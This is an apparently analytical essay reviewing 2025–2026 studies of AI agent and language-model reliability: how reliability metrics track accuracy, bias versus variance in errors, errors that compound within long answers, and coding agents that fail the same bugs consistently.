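On these figures, more capable agents are more reliable. Across all 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The disagreement is about how fast reliability improves compared with accuracy, and that comparison depends heavily on how the reliability score is calculated.

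Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and even the last-placed agent scores 0.92 on it. That third can't rise as much as accuracy does. Reliability's lag behind accuracy looks smaller in relative terms. From the last-placed agent to the first, the error rate falls by 70%, from 83% to 25%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

Predictability is not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. They measure it with the Brier score, which they calculate as one minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and its result (0 for failure, 1 for success). An agent that always reports full confidence therefore gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Predictability accounts for over three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between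 the first agent and the last. Much of the apparent gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$, which is zero at 50% accuracy but 0.44 at 16.7%. On the dashboard, the agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55, while the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Some of the small models may also be consistent because they fail every time.

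One way to allow for this is to calculate

$$\frac{C-(2a-1)^2}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from differences between runs. It averages about 76% for the four most accurate agents on the dashboard and 65% for the other eleven. The calculation is rough because each figure combines two benchmarks, but it suggests that the most capable agents are somewhat steadier.

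Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy ensures reliability only when it is nearly perfect. They think agents doing unsupervised, high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that current designs are on track for it. They answer the objection that consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool, by saying that users can drop or reweight any dimension of reliability. They admit that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, but they fixed the list before running the experiments.

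They also concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They consider that unlikely because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Small differences between successive models deserve little weight. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding benchmark in which it took about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks and five runs.

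### Systematic error and scatter

An agent can fail because it makes the same mistake every time or because its results scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how far individual attempts stray from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0% the model makes the same errors every time, and at 100% its errors cancel out on average.

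The measure has a simple meaning for pass/fail results, such as the unit tests that Hägele and colleagues used to score code. If a model passes test $i$ with probability $p_i$, its error on that test is $1-p_i$, its squared bias is $(1-p_i)^2$ and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Over many tests,

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

This is the chance that a model would succeed if it retried a randomly chosen failure. Model A from the earlier example, which always fails on the same tenth of its questions, scores 0%. Model B, which succeeds nine times in ten on every question, scores 90%.

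Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They generally took at least 30 samples per question, covering science and general knowledge, programming, and AI safety.

| What changes | Effect on the share of error from variance |
|---|---|
| Questions that need longer reasoning or more actions | Rises |
| A larger Qwen3 model, on easy questions | Falls |
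| A larger Qwen3 model, on the hardest questions | Stays level or rises, with a lot of noise |
| An instruction to reason for longer | Falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several attempts | Falls |

The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.06 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06. The share from variance doubles from 25% to 50%, although total error falls by 70%. Error-incoherence, which measures this share, can therefore rise even as a model becomes less erratic. When it rises, retries or averaging could remove a larger share of the remaining errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and bias didn't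 change.

The result on length is harder to interpret. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but much more of their error came from variance. Long reasoning could still be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may both write more and reach a different answer each time. When the researchers made models reason for longer, error-incoherence mostly went down.

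Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning. A co-author replied under the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. The objection is a good one, because a model with a fixed goal could still score high on the paper's measure of incoherence if it pursued that goal clumsily.

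### Errors that build up within an answer

Results can also get worse within a single attempt. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) studied long factual answers from 11 open-weight models in the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, using Claude to check each claim against the web. It defines the "initial knowledge gap" as the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer, and "degradation" as the relative rise in that rate by the end.

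Across the models and three benchmarks, larger models had an initial gap up to 7 times smaller and degradation up to 39 times greater. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The table gives the results for four Qwen3 models on one of the benchmarks, LongFact++, and the end-of-answer rate those results imply.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
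|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

The last column is approximate because the other two come from different statistical models. The largest model is the most accurate at both the start and the end of an answer. Over whole answers, the share of supported claims rises from 37% for the smallest model to 75% for the largest. Degradation grows with model size mainly because it is measured as a percentage of the starting error rate, which is lower for larger models. In percentage points, the error rate rises by about 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion model and 17 for the largest.

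The 39-fold figure comes from a benchmark of biographies, where the problem is worse. It compares the 32-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had 90% of its claims unsupported at the start of its answers. That rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms before reaching 100%, while the larger model's rate started at 14% and could rise sevenfold. The measure therefore can't support a claim nearly as strong as the one in the title. The data do show that large models lose accuracy as an answer goes on, so the beginning of a long answer is a poor guide to the accuracy of its end.

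There is better evidence that one error leads to another. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one, which implies that the rate after an unsupported one fell from about 80% to 50%. The larger model made fewer errors in both situations, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 6 percentage points to 21.

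Chakrabarti found that neighbouring claims tended to go wrong together even in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation that they do so because they concern the same obscure subject. In an experiment, a procedure compared each model's word probabilities with those of a stronger model. When the two diverged too far, it suppressed the words on which they disagreed unusually much, while keeping their average disagreement fixed. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models. Early choices therefore affect later ones, although the method may also draw on the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti presents the method as an upper limit on what such control could achieve.

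Follow-on errors are also harder to detect. A standard method looks for disagreement in meaning between repeated samples, but its signal was about 30% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim. Once a model has stated a false premise, it may continue from it quite consistently across samples.

### Where stronger models are steadier

Other tests show the usual pattern, in which more capable models are also more reliable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models ten versions of each instruction and counted a success only if they followed all ten. Newer and larger models generally did better. GPT-5 scored 18.3% lower on this measure than on the original instructions, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 61.8% lower. Size wasn't the only cause, because Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0 and its predecessor of the same size scored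 57.1. The paraphrase study described earlier also found that the strongest models' performance depended less on wording.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured how much the number of steps an agent took varied between runs. Of four models, Claude varied the least on two benchmarks and was also the most accurate on the coding tasks. But an agent can take the same number of steps each time and still get different results, so this is only indirect evidence about reliability.

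Even strong agents can be very inconsistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents scored two to three times higher on pass@3, which requires one success in three attempts, than on pass^3, which requires all three to succeed. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several were flawless on the runs they completed but failed entirely on others. A user would at least notice that kind of failure and could run the model again.

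### Coding agents that fail every time

A coding study from March 2026 found failures that users would be less likely to notice. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 real software bugs. An attempt succeeded if the model's patch (its change to the code) passed the project's tests. The table shows each model's success rate and the number of bugs for which it submitted five patches that all failed.

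| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Bugs with five wrong patches | Share of all failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 80% |

If GPT-5 had had the same 44% chance on every bug, it would have failed all five attempts on about three of the 50, not 19, so most of its failures were consistent. Claude was the stronger model but failed less consistently, so the results don't support a rule that capable models fail in the same way each time. Gemini's 16% is misleadingly low because it leaves out five bugs for which the model never submitted a patch. It often repeated the same commands on these until it ran out of steps. Counting those bugs, at least 36% of its failed attempts were on bugs it never fixed.

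Mehta's claim that the wrong patches for a bug were nearly identical goes too far. For the bugs GPT-5 consistently failed to fix, the text of its patches overlapped by 27% on average, compared with 29% across all 50 bugs. Patches for unrelated bugs overlapped by only 1%, but two attempts at the same bug will usually edit the same part of the program whether they succeed or not. Individual cases are more convincing. In one, the right fix was to remove a conversion the program performed silently. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it on all five attempts, and GPT-5 made the same misreading.

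Mehta also gave the models ten bug reports after fixing the bugs, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Every model edited the correct code on at least 60% of its attempts. These coding agents thus still showed the tendency Zhou and colleagues described, to answer when it would be better not to, even as some chatbots learned to abstain.

Consistent failures are easier to plan around if users can tell where they will occur. Suppose a bookkeeping agent mishandles every credit note but no other document. Testing it on one credit note reveals the problem, and the firm can give credit notes to a clerk and trust the agent with the rest. If the agent mishandles one document in ten at random, a test on ten documents has a 35% chance of showing no errors, and the firm has to check every document afterwards.

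When answers can be checked dependably, retrying fixes most of the random errors but, as with Model A, none of the consistent ones. Retrying had the same limit in Mehta's figures, where taking the best of three attempts raised GPT-5's success rate from 44% to 58%. If the attempts had been independent, with an equal chance of success on every bug, the rate would have risen to 83%.

In practice, it is hard to know which tasks a model will consistently fail. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so only the tests showed which bugs it couldn't fix. It was somewhat more likely to fail consistently on bugs where its attempts were shorter, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing the code, or to write a failing test first, left its success rate between 44% and 46%.

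Switching models looks more promising. GPT-5 fixed 31 of the 50 bugs at least once in five attempts, while the four models together fixed 42. Some of that gain may come from the extra tries, since the four models had 20 attempts at each bug. No model fixed any of the other eight bugs.
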